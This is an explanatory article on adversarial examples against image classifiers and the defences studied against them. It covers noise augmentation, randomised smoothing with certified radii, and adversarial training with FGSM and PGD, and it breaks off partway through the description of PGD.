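# Adversarial training and data augmentation with distorted inputs

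## What are adversarial examples, and what does training on distorted inputs mean?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The usual illustration, also used in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), is a photograph of a panda that a program labels correctly. Someone then changes the colours so slightly that a person comparing the two pictures sees no difference, but the program names a different animal.

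Training on distorted inputs is a family of defences against such errors. The developer trains the model on altered pictures, with or without clean ones, and keeps the correct label on each. If the alterations are random (noise, blur, a shifted crop), the method is random augmentation. If the developer generates them by attacking the current version of the model during training, the method is adversarial training. In its guide to attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, counts adversarial training among the most promising defences, alongside methods that prove a prediction cannot change. NIST also warns that researchers in this field have a history of testing defences against weak attacks, and that stronger attacks later broke those defences.

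### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. A computer represents a colour photograph as a long row of numbers, three per pixel, for the brightness of red, green and blue. Most classifiers in this field are neural networks, which pass that row through many layers of multiplication and addition, with a simple nonlinear step after each. The numbers they multiply by are called parameters, or weights, and are written together as $\theta$. The network outputs a probability for every label, and the label with the highest probability is the prediction.

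Before training, the weights are random and the predictions are useless. To improve them, the developer needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is on one example. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) write the loss as $L(\theta, x, y)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ is the input and $y$ is the correct label. A common choice is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. On a picture of a panda, the loss is about 0.1 if the network gives "panda" a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gives "panda" a probability of 0.01.

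The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, $\nabla_\theta L$, is a list with one entry per weight. Each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises and all the others stay put. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of this list from the weights,

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x, y),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, and then does the same again with other examples, many thousands of times. In practice each step uses the average over a small random batch of training examples, which is why the method has the name stochastic gradient descent.

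The same calculation works if we hold the weights fixed and treat the picture's colour values as the adjustable numbers. It then yields $\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, with one entry per colour value. A gradient attack uses these entries to nudge each colour value in the direction that increases the loss, whereas training changes the weights to reduce it.

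### Three image collections

Most of the evidence comes from three public collections of labelled images. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). CIFAR-100 has the same number of images in the same format, but in 100 classes of 600 images each. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the version of ImageNet in use since 2012 has 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 photographs for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing.

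### How large a change the attacker may make

An attacker who swaps the panda for a photograph of a bus has exposed no error at all, so the definition needs a limit on the change. Write the change as $\delta$, a list of the same length as the input, so that the altered input is $x + \delta$. Researchers measure the size of $\delta$ with a norm, and two norms dominate:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

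The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any one value, and the $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest size the attacker may use, measured in the norm the researcher has picked.

The most familiar budget is $\varepsilon = 8/255$ in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers, most often gives CIFAR-10 results at this setting, but disputes whether so strong an alteration is realistic. Computers store each colour value in one byte, as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide it by 255 to get a number between 0 and 1. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets every colour value of every pixel move by at most 8 steps, up or down. A red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112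 to 128, but a red value of 3 can fall only to 0, because the result must still be a valid picture. Attack programs enforce this by clipping values to the valid range, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes.

This restriction is visually tight, but it still allows an enormous number of images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values (32 × 32 × 3), and if each can take 17 settings, the attacker has up to $17^{3072}$ candidates, a number with nearly 3,800 digits. Nobody can try them all, which is why the input gradient matters so much.

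The choice of norm also changes which alterations count as small. If the attacker moves all 3,072 values by the full 8 steps, the alteration has an $\ell_\infty$ size of 8/255, or about 0.03, and an $\ell_2$ size of about 1.74. If the attacker instead changes only one colour value of one pixel, from 0 to 255, both sizes are 1. This second alteration is smaller than the first under the $\ell_2$ norm but about thirty times larger under the $\ell_\infty$ norm. A classifier that withstands every change within one budget may therefore have no protection against a change that only the other budget permits.

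*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) justifies the $\ell_\infty$ norm by the precision of the data. An 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a sensible classifier should not react if every value changes by less than that. This argument does not justify a limit of 8/255, which is eight times the rounding step. Mądry and colleagues argue that the allowed set should capture which pictures look alike to people, and that the $\ell_\infty$ limit is a workable stand-in, though they leave fuller notions of visual similarity to future research. For example, a photograph shifted sideways by two pixels looks the same to people, but its distance from the original can be huge in either norm.

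### What the attacker wants and knows

The budget is one part of a threat model, which states what the attacker may change, by how much, and what he knows about the model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and treats it as necessary for science as well as security. Without a threat model, a claim that a classifier "resists attack" is either impossible to refute or trivially false. A sceptic can try to refute the claim once it specifies a test set, a norm, a budget and the attacker's level of knowledge.

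*An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) separates untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong label, from targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong label. Both this paper and NIST also distinguish evasion from poisoning. In evasion, the attacker alters the inputs to a trained model, as with adversarial examples. In poisoning, the attacker tampers with the data the model learns from. Adversarial training is easy to confuse with poisoning because it also puts hostile inputs into the training set, but the defender adds them and gives them correct labels.

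Attackers differ in how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its design and weights, and can calculate the input gradient exactly. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals, but can typically submit inputs and see the outputs, sometimes with probabilities and sometimes only as a final label. Grey-box attackers fall in between. They may, for example, know the network's layout but not its weights. NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical, but says white-box attacks are still worth studying because they test a system against the worst case. Keeping the weights secret offers limited protection, because an attacker can train a substitute model, build adversarial examples against it, and try them on the real target, where they often work.

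### From discovery to defence

Errors of this kind predate deep learning. NIST traces early instances to theoretical work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to two 2004 papers on spam filters. The 2004 papers showed that adversarial examples exist for the simple linear classifiers then in use. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues and, independently, Battista Biggio and colleagues used gradients to construct such inputs systematically. Szegedy's group did so for deep networks that classify images, and coined the term "adversarial examples".

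Two of that group's observations shaped later work. On some image collections, including ImageNet, people could not tell the altered pictures from the originals. The same altered picture also often fooled other networks, including networks with a different design or trained on a different part of the data, so the errors were not just an accident of one training run.

Szegedy's group had already tried training on a mixture of clean and adversarial images, but their method was too slow to produce the large number of adversarial images that training needs, because it solved an optimisation problem for each one. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step along the sign of the input gradient and needs only one gradient calculation. This made it practical to generate new adversarial examples against the current version of the model throughout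 training.

They presented the procedure as a form of data augmentation, the established practice of enlarging a training set with altered copies of its own images. They noted that ordinary augmentation uses changes that the developer expects in the test set, such as an object a little further to the left, whereas adversarial training uses inputs that are "unlikely to occur naturally but that expose flaws" in the model.

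Both practices assume that the alteration leaves the correct label unchanged. No person relabels the distorted pictures. Goodfellow and colleagues describe the rule of thumb used instead, which is to copy the label from the nearby original. This is safe when the change is only a few brightness steps. But a heavy blur, or a crop that cuts out the cat, can make the copied label wrong, and the model then trains on a wrong answer.

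The problem has since spread well beyond image classifiers. In November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition of its guide, which now focuses on attacks against agentic systems, meaning AI systems that carry out actions instead of only returning a label.

### Distortions drawn at random and distortions searched for

A drawn distortion, such as a noise pattern or a blur strength, is sampled from a fixed distribution without using the model. A searched distortion is found by using the model's gradients or outputs to look for a change that harms its performance. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) describes the contrast as one between average-case performance on common distortions and worst-case performance on small, "classifier-tailored" ones.

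In symbols, random augmentation looks for weights that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T} \big[ L(\theta, t(x), y) \big],$$

where $t$ is a distortion drawn from a fixed collection $T$ and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. Adversarial training, in the formulation of Mądry and colleagues, looks for weights that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big],$$

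where $S$ is the set of changes that the budget allows. An average over distortions has become a maximum. The practical consequence is that $T$ stays the same throughout training, whereas the worst $\delta$ depends on $\theta$, so the developer has to search for it afresh whenever the weights move.

A linear model shows how much an attacker can gain by searching. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by a weight and adds up the results, and that every weight has the same size $m$, some positive and some negative. The attacker raises each value with a positive weight by 8/255 and lowers each value with a negative weight by the same amount. The effects add up, and the output shifts by 3,072 × 8/255 × $m$, or about 96$m$. If coin tosses decide whether each value goes up or down, the effects mostly cancel, so the average shift is zero and the typical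 shift is about 1.7$m$. The two alterations have the same size in both norms, but the attacker's moves the output about 55 times as far as the random one typically does. Goodfellow and colleagues made the general form of this argument and hypothesised that deep networks behave linearly enough for it to apply to them too.

The distortions in use fall into a handful of families.

| Family | What it alters | Drawn or searched for |
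|---|---|---|
| Additive noise | Each colour value separately, as a sensor does in poor light | Drawn |
| Blur and weather | Fine detail, by smearing neighbouring pixels together or laying snow, frost or fog over the scene | Drawn |
| Compression | Detail that a format such as JPEG discards, with visible artefacts in its place | Drawn: the format's rules and a quality setting fix the result |
| Geometric change | The position of the content: crops, mirror images, shifts, rotations, local stretching | Usually drawn, though an attacker can search over shifts and angles |
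| Occlusion and mixing of images | A region, hidden or replaced, or the whole picture, blended with another one | Drawn in ordinary augmentation; attackers also search for patches and stickers |
| Norm-bounded adversarial change | Any or all colour values, within the budget $\varepsilon$ | Searched for |
| Changes in a model's internal features | The intermediate numbers that a network calculates between input and output | Searched for in adversarial training; random versions also exist |

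Researchers call distortions that arise without an attacker corruptions, and the main kinds are noise, blur, weather and compression. Hendrycks and Dietterich tie most of them to a physical cause. Shot noise comes from the discrete nature of light, motion blur from a moving camera, and frost from ice crystals on a lens. The last row of the table covers changes to values inside the network, which are used only in training because neither a camera nor an outside attacker can make them directly.

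Attackers also use simpler distortions. NIST describes a study in which Apruzzese and colleagues examined a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fraudulent copies of real websites. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, they found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images, without using gradients. Such changes can easily exceed an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, so a defence that works perfectly within that budget might not stop them.

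## Does training on random noise stop an attacker?

In noise augmentation, the developer adds a fresh random number to each colour value at every training step. The numbers usually come from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1. Training on this noise makes a classifier somewhat harder to attack, but much less so than its accuracy on noisy pictures would suggest. Noise gives a provable defence only when the classifier also adds it at test time and takes a vote over its predictions for many noisy copies of the picture.

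### Noise as a penalty on the weights

In a linear model with squared error, the effect of the noise has an exact formula. Let the model output $w \cdot x$, the sum of the inputs multiplied by their weights, and let $t$ be the target. With noise $\xi$ on the input, the squared error is

$$\big(w \cdot (x+\xi) - t\big)^2 = (w \cdot x - t)^2 + 2\,(w \cdot x - t)(w \cdot \xi) + (w \cdot \xi)^2.$$

Now average over the noise. The middle term disappears because every $\xi_i$ has mean zero. In the last term, products of two different entries also average to zero, since the entries are independent, and each $\xi_i^2$ averages to $\sigma^2$. That leaves

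$$\mathbb{E}_\xi \big(w \cdot (x+\xi) - t\big)^2 = (w \cdot x - t)^2 + \sigma^2 \|w\|_2^2.$$

This holds no matter how large the noise is. On average, training on noisy inputs is the same as training on clean inputs with a penalty on large weights, which statisticians call ridge regression. Doubling $\sigma$ quadruples the penalty.

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, extended the result to neural networks, where it is only approximate. He expanded the network's output as a Taylor series in the noise and kept terms up to the second order. This gave a penalty on the squared slopes of the output, plus an awkward term that involves its curvature and can be negative. Bishop then showed that the curvature term averages out at the minimum, because there the network's output is already very close to the average target. For plain squared error, the remaining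 penalty is

$$\sigma^2 \; \mathbb{E}_x \Big[ \sum_k \sum_i \Big( \frac{\partial y_k}{\partial x_i} \Big)^2 \Big],$$

where $y_k$ is the network's $k$-th output. The slopes of a linear model are its weights, so in that case the formula reduces to $\sigma^2\|w\|_2^2$.

The derivation requires noise that has mean zero, is uncorrelated between inputs, and is small enough that higher-order terms are negligible. It also requires a large data set and a network flexible enough to match the average target at every input. Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2011), in *Adding noise to the input of a model*, derived the higher-order terms that Bishop dropped. Dhifallah and Lu (2021), in *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training*, studied a random feature model, a simplified network in which training adjusts only the last layer. They found that Gaussian noise again amounts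 to a ridge penalty, but with unequal weights, as the number of noisy copies goes to infinity.

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, multiplies each term of Bishop's penalty by $1/(y(1-y))$. If the output $y$ is the usual logistic function of a score $a$, its slope is $y(1-y)$ times the slope of $a$, so each term becomes $y(1-y)(\partial a/\partial x_i)^2$. The factor $y(1-y)$ is 0.25 when the network gives a probability of 0.5, but only about 0.01 when it gives 0.99. Small noise therefore flattens the score least on pictures the network already classifies confidently.

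### How much more an attacker can do

Noise training limits $\|w\|_2$, but the amount an attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget can shift the score depends on the $\ell_1$ norm, $\|w\|_1 = \sum_i |w_i|$. The earlier coin-toss example used weights of equal size. For weights of any size, random changes of $\pm\varepsilon$ shift the score with variance $\varepsilon^2 \sum_i w_i^2$, so the typical shift is $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$. An attacker who chooses the signs shifts it by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$.

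The attacker's advantage is the ratio $\|w\|_1 / \|w\|_2$. It is 1 if only one weight is nonzero, and its maximum, for $d$ inputs, is $\sqrt d$, reached when all weights have the same size. For a CIFAR-10 image the maximum is $\sqrt{3072}$, the factor of about 55 in the coin-toss example. For an ImageNet photograph at the common size of 224 by 224 pixels, it is about 388.

The gap is wider still in the training objective. If the model's error on the clean input is $r$, random signs raise the average squared error from $r^2$ to $r^2 + \varepsilon^2\|w\|_2^2$, while the worst change raises it to $(|r| + \varepsilon\|w\|_1)^2$. When the model fits the clean input perfectly and all weights are equal, the second figure is 3,072 times the first on CIFAR-10. To penalise the weights as heavily with noise alone, the developer would need a $\sigma$ about 55 times the attacker's $\varepsilon$. For a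 budget of 8/255, $\sigma$ would be about 1.74, which would obscure the picture because the whole brightness range is only 1.

### Errors in noise and errors nearby

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that robustness to noise and robustness to attack are closely linked, although the previous argument makes them look almost unrelated. They argue that adversarial examples lie about as close to a picture as you would expect from the model's error rate on noisy copies of it.

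Their starting point is a classifier with a flat boundary between right and wrong answers, at distance $D$ from a clean picture. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation $\sigma$, whatever the size of the picture. A noisy copy is misclassified when this number exceeds $D$. If $\mu$ is the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong, then

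$$D = -\sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian number falls below $t$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about −2.33 and the nearest error lies at a distance of about 0.23. The typical length of the noise itself is $\sigma\sqrt d$, or 5.54 on CIFAR-10. So a classifier can be right on 99 of every 100 noisy copies and still have an error more than 20 times closer than those copies are. In three dimensions the typical noise length would be only 0.17, and nobody would find the error surprisingly close.

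Real networks have curved boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. Some were trained normally, some with Gaussian noise, and one CIFAR-10 model was trained with the adversarial method of Mądry's group. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which the classifier got 1% of noisy copies wrong, then searched for the nearest error with PGD, a repeated gradient attack. For most pictures, the distance to that error was close to what the formula predicts for a flat boundary. The adversarially trained model departed most from the formula, with errors further away than predicted. The measured distances are upper limits, because an attack can miss a closer error.

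In one example, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of another panda image "miniature poodle" at $\sigma = 0.08$. The formula gives an estimated distance of 0.246 to the nearest poodle error, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. But an attack that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the estimated distance. The rate of a particular error in noise can therefore give a fair estimate of the distance to that error, but a different kind of error may be much closer.

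The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a firmer result because it holds for a boundary of any shape. If a classifier errs on a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies of a picture, with $\mu$ below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. At $\sigma = 0.1$ and 1% error, at least half of the noisy copies are within about 0.23 of an error. The theorem covers distances from the noisy copies, so it does not prove that the clean original is equally close to an error.

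Ford and colleagues found that both noise augmentation and adversarial training raised the noise level that networks tolerated and the distance to the nearest error. Noise augmentation had the larger effect on noise tolerance, and adversarial training had the larger effect on distance. On CIFAR-10 images with speckle noise, accuracy was 62.8% for the ordinary network, 81.8% for the adversarially trained one, and 91.1% for one trained on Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.1$. They also tested several published ImageNet defences, such as JPEG compression and random resizing, that better attacks had already broken. None of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise either, so a noise test is a simple way to catch a defence that only looks strong.

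They found one clear exception, on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. An adversarially trained model that withstood small $\ell_\infty$ changes correctly classified 78.2% of digits with Gaussian noise of $\sigma = 0.3$, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary model. The adversarially trained model seems to have learned to round each pixel to black or white, which removes small changes but does not help with large ones.

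The $\sqrt d$ argument and Ford's formula are compatible because both follow from the same geometry. Random noise is spread over thousands of directions, so little of it points in the one direction an attacker needs. Training on noise does push the boundary away, but only to the extent that it lowers the error rate in noise, and at low noise levels that rate would have to be extremely small. Suppose a developer wants no errors within an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.5 of a picture. With a flat boundary, the error rate at $\sigma = 0.1$ must be below about 3 in 10 million, and a test on a few thousand noisy copies would be far too small to confirm that. An error rate of 2.3% is enough at $\sigma = 0.25$, and 16% is enough at $\sigma = 0.5$.

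Heavier noise makes pictures harder to classify. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise with $\sigma = 0.15$, and it reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training pictures but only 77.5% on noisy test pictures. At $\sigma = 0.25$, test accuracy fell to 62.2%. More data might close part of this gap. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) used a controlled visual task on which they could approximate training on unlimited data. Confining the attacker to realistic inputs cut adversarial errors by 90%, and training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect. The remaining errors tended to be on pictures close to the true dividing line between classes. This is encouraging for noise training, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures and no known true dividing line.

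### From noisy copies to a guarantee

Randomised smoothing uses noise at test time as well as in training. Lecuyer and colleagues were the first to prove a robustness guarantee for it, using tools from differential privacy, a theory of how to hide one person's data in published statistics. Their bound was loose, so the classifier was always more robust than the bound guaranteed. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the best possible bound for Gaussian noise.

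1. Train an ordinary network, the base classifier, on pictures with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$.
2. To classify a new picture, make 100 noisy copies at the same $\sigma$, run each through the network, and note the most common label.
3. Make 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many receive that label.
4. From the count, calculate a lower bound $\underline{p}$ on the true probability of the label under noise. Cohen and colleagues set the bound so that it is wrong at most once in 1,000 times.
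5. If $\underline{p}$ is above one half, return the label together with the certified radius $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p})$. Otherwise abstain.

No change with an $\ell_2$ length below $R$ can alter the outcome of the vote. Take $\sigma = 0.25$ and a top label with a probability of 0.99. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is about 2.33, the radius is about 0.58. An attacker could use that allowance to move one colour value by 148 of its 255 steps, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by fewer than 3 steps each. (If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound is slightly under 0.99 and the radius comes to about 0.57.)

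The proof starts from the worst network that would still give the observed vote. Fix a change $\delta$ and consider every possible base classifier that gives the top label to a share $p$ of the noisy copies of $x$. The one most vulnerable to $\delta$ turns out to have a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. If the picture moves by $\delta$, this classifier still returns the top label with probability

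$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Every other base classifier does at least as well, so the guarantee holds for a network of any design, with any training.

The radius has the same formula as Ford's distance, with $\mu = 1 - p$. Ford and colleagues use it to estimate how far away a network's nearest error is, and the estimate can be wrong if the boundary is curved. Cohen and colleagues can prove that the nearest error is at least this far away, because they apply the formula to the vote and not to the network's answer on a single picture. The base classifier may have errors very close to the clean picture, but they don't change the vote if they affect only a small share of the noisy copies.

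The proof does not require training on noise, but getting useful results does. A network trained only on clean pictures performs badly on heavily noisy ones, and its votes are spread across classes. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares Lecuyer's method with and without noise in training, using Laplace noise on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_1$ radius of 0.5. The method certified correct labels for 55.7% of test pictures with noise in training and 10.6% without it, which is about what guessing among the ten classes would achieve.

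The strength of the training noise matters too. *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training* (Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff, 2019) compared noise augmentation with stability training, which penalises differences between a network's outputs on the clean and distorted copies of a picture. When noise was added to every training picture, augmentation beat stability training only near the noise level chosen for the comparison and did worse at other levels. Poor settings also badly reduced accuracy. Cohen and colleagues likewise got lower certified accuracy when the noise differed between training and testing, especially when the training noise was weaker.

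### Certified accuracies since 2019

Certified accuracy at radius $r$ is the share of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least $r$. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3. They wrote that no other certified defence had proved feasible on full-size ImageNet pictures. This robustness came with lower accuracy on undistorted pictures. The classifier with 49% at radius 0.5 labelled 67% of them correctly, and the one with 12% at radius 3 labelled only 44% correctly.

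The noise level controls the trade-off between clean accuracy and certified radius. On CIFAR-10, smoothing with $\sigma = 0.12$ kept 83% clean accuracy but certified no images at radius 0.5, whereas $\sigma = 1$ certified 34% of images at that radius with 47% clean accuracy. The radius also cannot exceed about 3.8$\sigma$, because the statistical bound on $p$ stays just below 1 even if all 100,000 noisy copies agree.

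Adversarial training raises these figures. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, designed an attack on the vote. It averages the network's probabilities over several noisy copies of a picture, then searches for a change that lowers the average for the correct label. During training they found such a change for each picture, added noise to the altered picture, and updated the network on the result. At radius 0.5, certified accuracy rose from 49% to 56% on ImageNet and from 43% to 58% on CIFAR-10, where extra pre-training or unlabelled pictures raised it to 63%. Adversarial training alone provides no proof, but the certificate is valid however the network was trained, so the higher figures are as well founded as the old ones. Ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier helped noticeably less, because it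 does not prepare the network for noisy copies.

Later methods clean each noisy copy with a denoiser before the classifier labels it. The denoiser is typically a diffusion model, a kind of image generator that learns by removing noise from pictures. With this approach, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports 79% clean accuracy on ImageNet, with certified accuracy of 74% at radius 0.5 and 56% at radius 1.5. That 56% is higher than the 2019 classifier's certified accuracy at radius 0.5.

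| $\ell_2$ radius | CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues, no extra data | ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues | ImageNet, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 43% | 58% | 49% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 22% | 38% | 37% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 14% | 29% | 29% | 56% |

The 2019 columns use the best classifier for each radius, while the last column describes a single one.

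*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) addresses the trade-off by choosing a noise level for each picture. But an attacker might alter the picture so that the system picks a different noise level, and Cohen's proof assumes the same $\sigma$ everywhere. The paper proves that the guarantee still holds if $\sigma$ is constant within the certified distance. The method therefore also smooths the network that chooses $\sigma$, certifies its choice, and reports the smaller of the two radii. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 was 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% higher, in relative terms, than with earlier methods that adapt the noise to the picture.

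The highest percentages of 2026 are for the $\ell_1$ norm. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing* reports 84.3% on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_1$ radius of 0.5 and 76.1% at a radius of 3, against 69.8% and 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. An $\ell_1$ limit caps the total size of all the changes, so at the same radius it allows the attacker much less than an $\ell_2$ limit does. The method also replaces part of the sampling with a calculation on a locally linear approximation of the network. Its figures therefore don't show an improvement on the $\ell_2$ results in the table.

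### The cost at test time

Certifying one picture with Cohen's method takes 100,100 runs of the network, compared with one run for ordinary classification. On a 2019 graphics card, this took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 picture and 110 seconds for an ImageNet one. At that speed, certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures would have taken about two months. Cohen and colleagues certified a sample of 500.

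Predicting a label without certifying a radius takes much less computation. With 100 noisy copies, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds and accuracy was 65%. The classifier abstained on 12% of pictures with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker who makes a change just inside the certified radius cannot make another label win, but can bring the vote so close to a tie that the classifier usually abstains.

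Some newer methods take more computing time and others take less. Sun's second network adds about 60% to inference time, while *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing* reports certification nearly ten times faster than standard smoothing. Computing time remains a common objection to certified defences. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, note that these defences often either slow inference substantially or do worse against actual attacks than adversarially trained networks.

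### Why large pictures are a problem for $\ell_\infty$ guarantees

Smoothing with Gaussian noise certifies robustness within an $\ell_2$ radius, but the usual budget of 8/255 is an $\ell_\infty$ limit. A change that moves all $d$ input values by $\varepsilon$ has an $\ell_2$ length of $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, so an $\ell_2$ radius of $R$ guarantees an $\ell_\infty$ radius of only $R/\sqrt d$.

This conversion still gives respectable results for small budgets on small pictures. Salman and colleagues used it to certify 68.2% of CIFAR-10 test pictures at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 2/255, above the previous best of 63.8%. A budget of 8/255 needs an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.74, and their certified accuracy at 1.75 was 24%. ImageNet is harder because its pictures are larger. At 224 by 224 pixels, an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.5 covers slightly less than one brightness step per colour value, and a budget of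 8/255 would need a radius of about 12.

No proof that uses only the noise level and the vote can remove this $\sqrt d$ factor. Cohen and colleagues showed that for any change longer than $R$, some base classifier would produce the observed vote on the original picture but a different winner on the altered one. The certified region is therefore exactly an $\ell_2$ ball, and the largest $\ell_\infty$ ball inside it has radius $R/\sqrt d$. A better certificate would need more information about the network or a different kind of noise.

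Other noise distributions have a similar problem if the noise is added to each colour value independently. The noise has to make the original and altered pictures hard to tell apart, even for someone who knows exactly which change to look for. That person can combine small clues from all $d$ colour values, which gives evidence about $\sqrt d$ times as strong as a single clue. To hide a change of $\varepsilon$ in every value, the noise must therefore have a spread of at least roughly $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes a series of negative results on smoothing, and attempts to certify regions of other shapes with other distributions.

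Higher resolution helps with $\ell_2$ guarantees, because a detailed picture stays recognisable under heavier noise. Cohen and colleagues proved a simple version of this. If a picture has twice as many pixels along each side, a classifier can average each block of four pixels, tolerate twice the noise, and certify twice the $\ell_2$ radius. But $\sqrt d$ also doubles, so the $\ell_\infty$ radius does not change.

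## How does adversarial training find its distortions and learn from them?

Adversarial training works directly with the $\ell_\infty$ budget that randomised smoothing handles badly, but it doesn't give the kind of proof that smoothing offers. At every training step, the developer attacks the current network, keeps the worst allowed change the attack finds for each picture, and updates the weights so that the network does better on the altered pictures. The outcome depends heavily on the attack. Some networks trained on a one-step attack score above 90% against that attack and 0% against one with several steps.

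### The objective in words

Mądry and colleagues write adversarial training as a min-max problem, $\min_\theta \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \big]$. The inner maximisation is an attack on a fixed network, which finds the allowed change $\delta$ that makes the loss on a picture $x$ as large as possible. The outer minimisation is training, which chooses the weights $\theta$ that make the average of these worst losses over all pictures as small as possible. Problems of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who studied them from the late 1930s.

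A small inner maximum would guarantee that no attack within the budget can succeed. If the worst cross-entropy loss for a picture is below 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), the correct label keeps more than half of the probability under every allowed change. But nobody can calculate the maximum exactly for a large network. An attack finds a harmful change, and the loss from that change is only a lower bound on the maximum. A developer who uses a weak attack therefore underestimates the worst loss and trains on pictures with weaker distortions than the worst ones allowed.

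### One gradient step or several

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) treats the loss as a straight slope around the picture. If $g = \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$ is the input gradient, a small change $\delta$ raises the loss by about $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$. Each entry of $\delta$ can be at most $\varepsilon$ in size, so the best choice is to move every entry to its limit in the direction of its own gradient entry:

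$$\delta_{\text{FGSM}} = \varepsilon \, \operatorname{sign}(g).$$

This is the worst change if the gradient is constant across the allowed box. In a deep network the gradient usually varies, so its value at the starting point can predict the loss at the edge of the box poorly.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. It starts from a random point $\delta^{(0)}$ in the box and repeats

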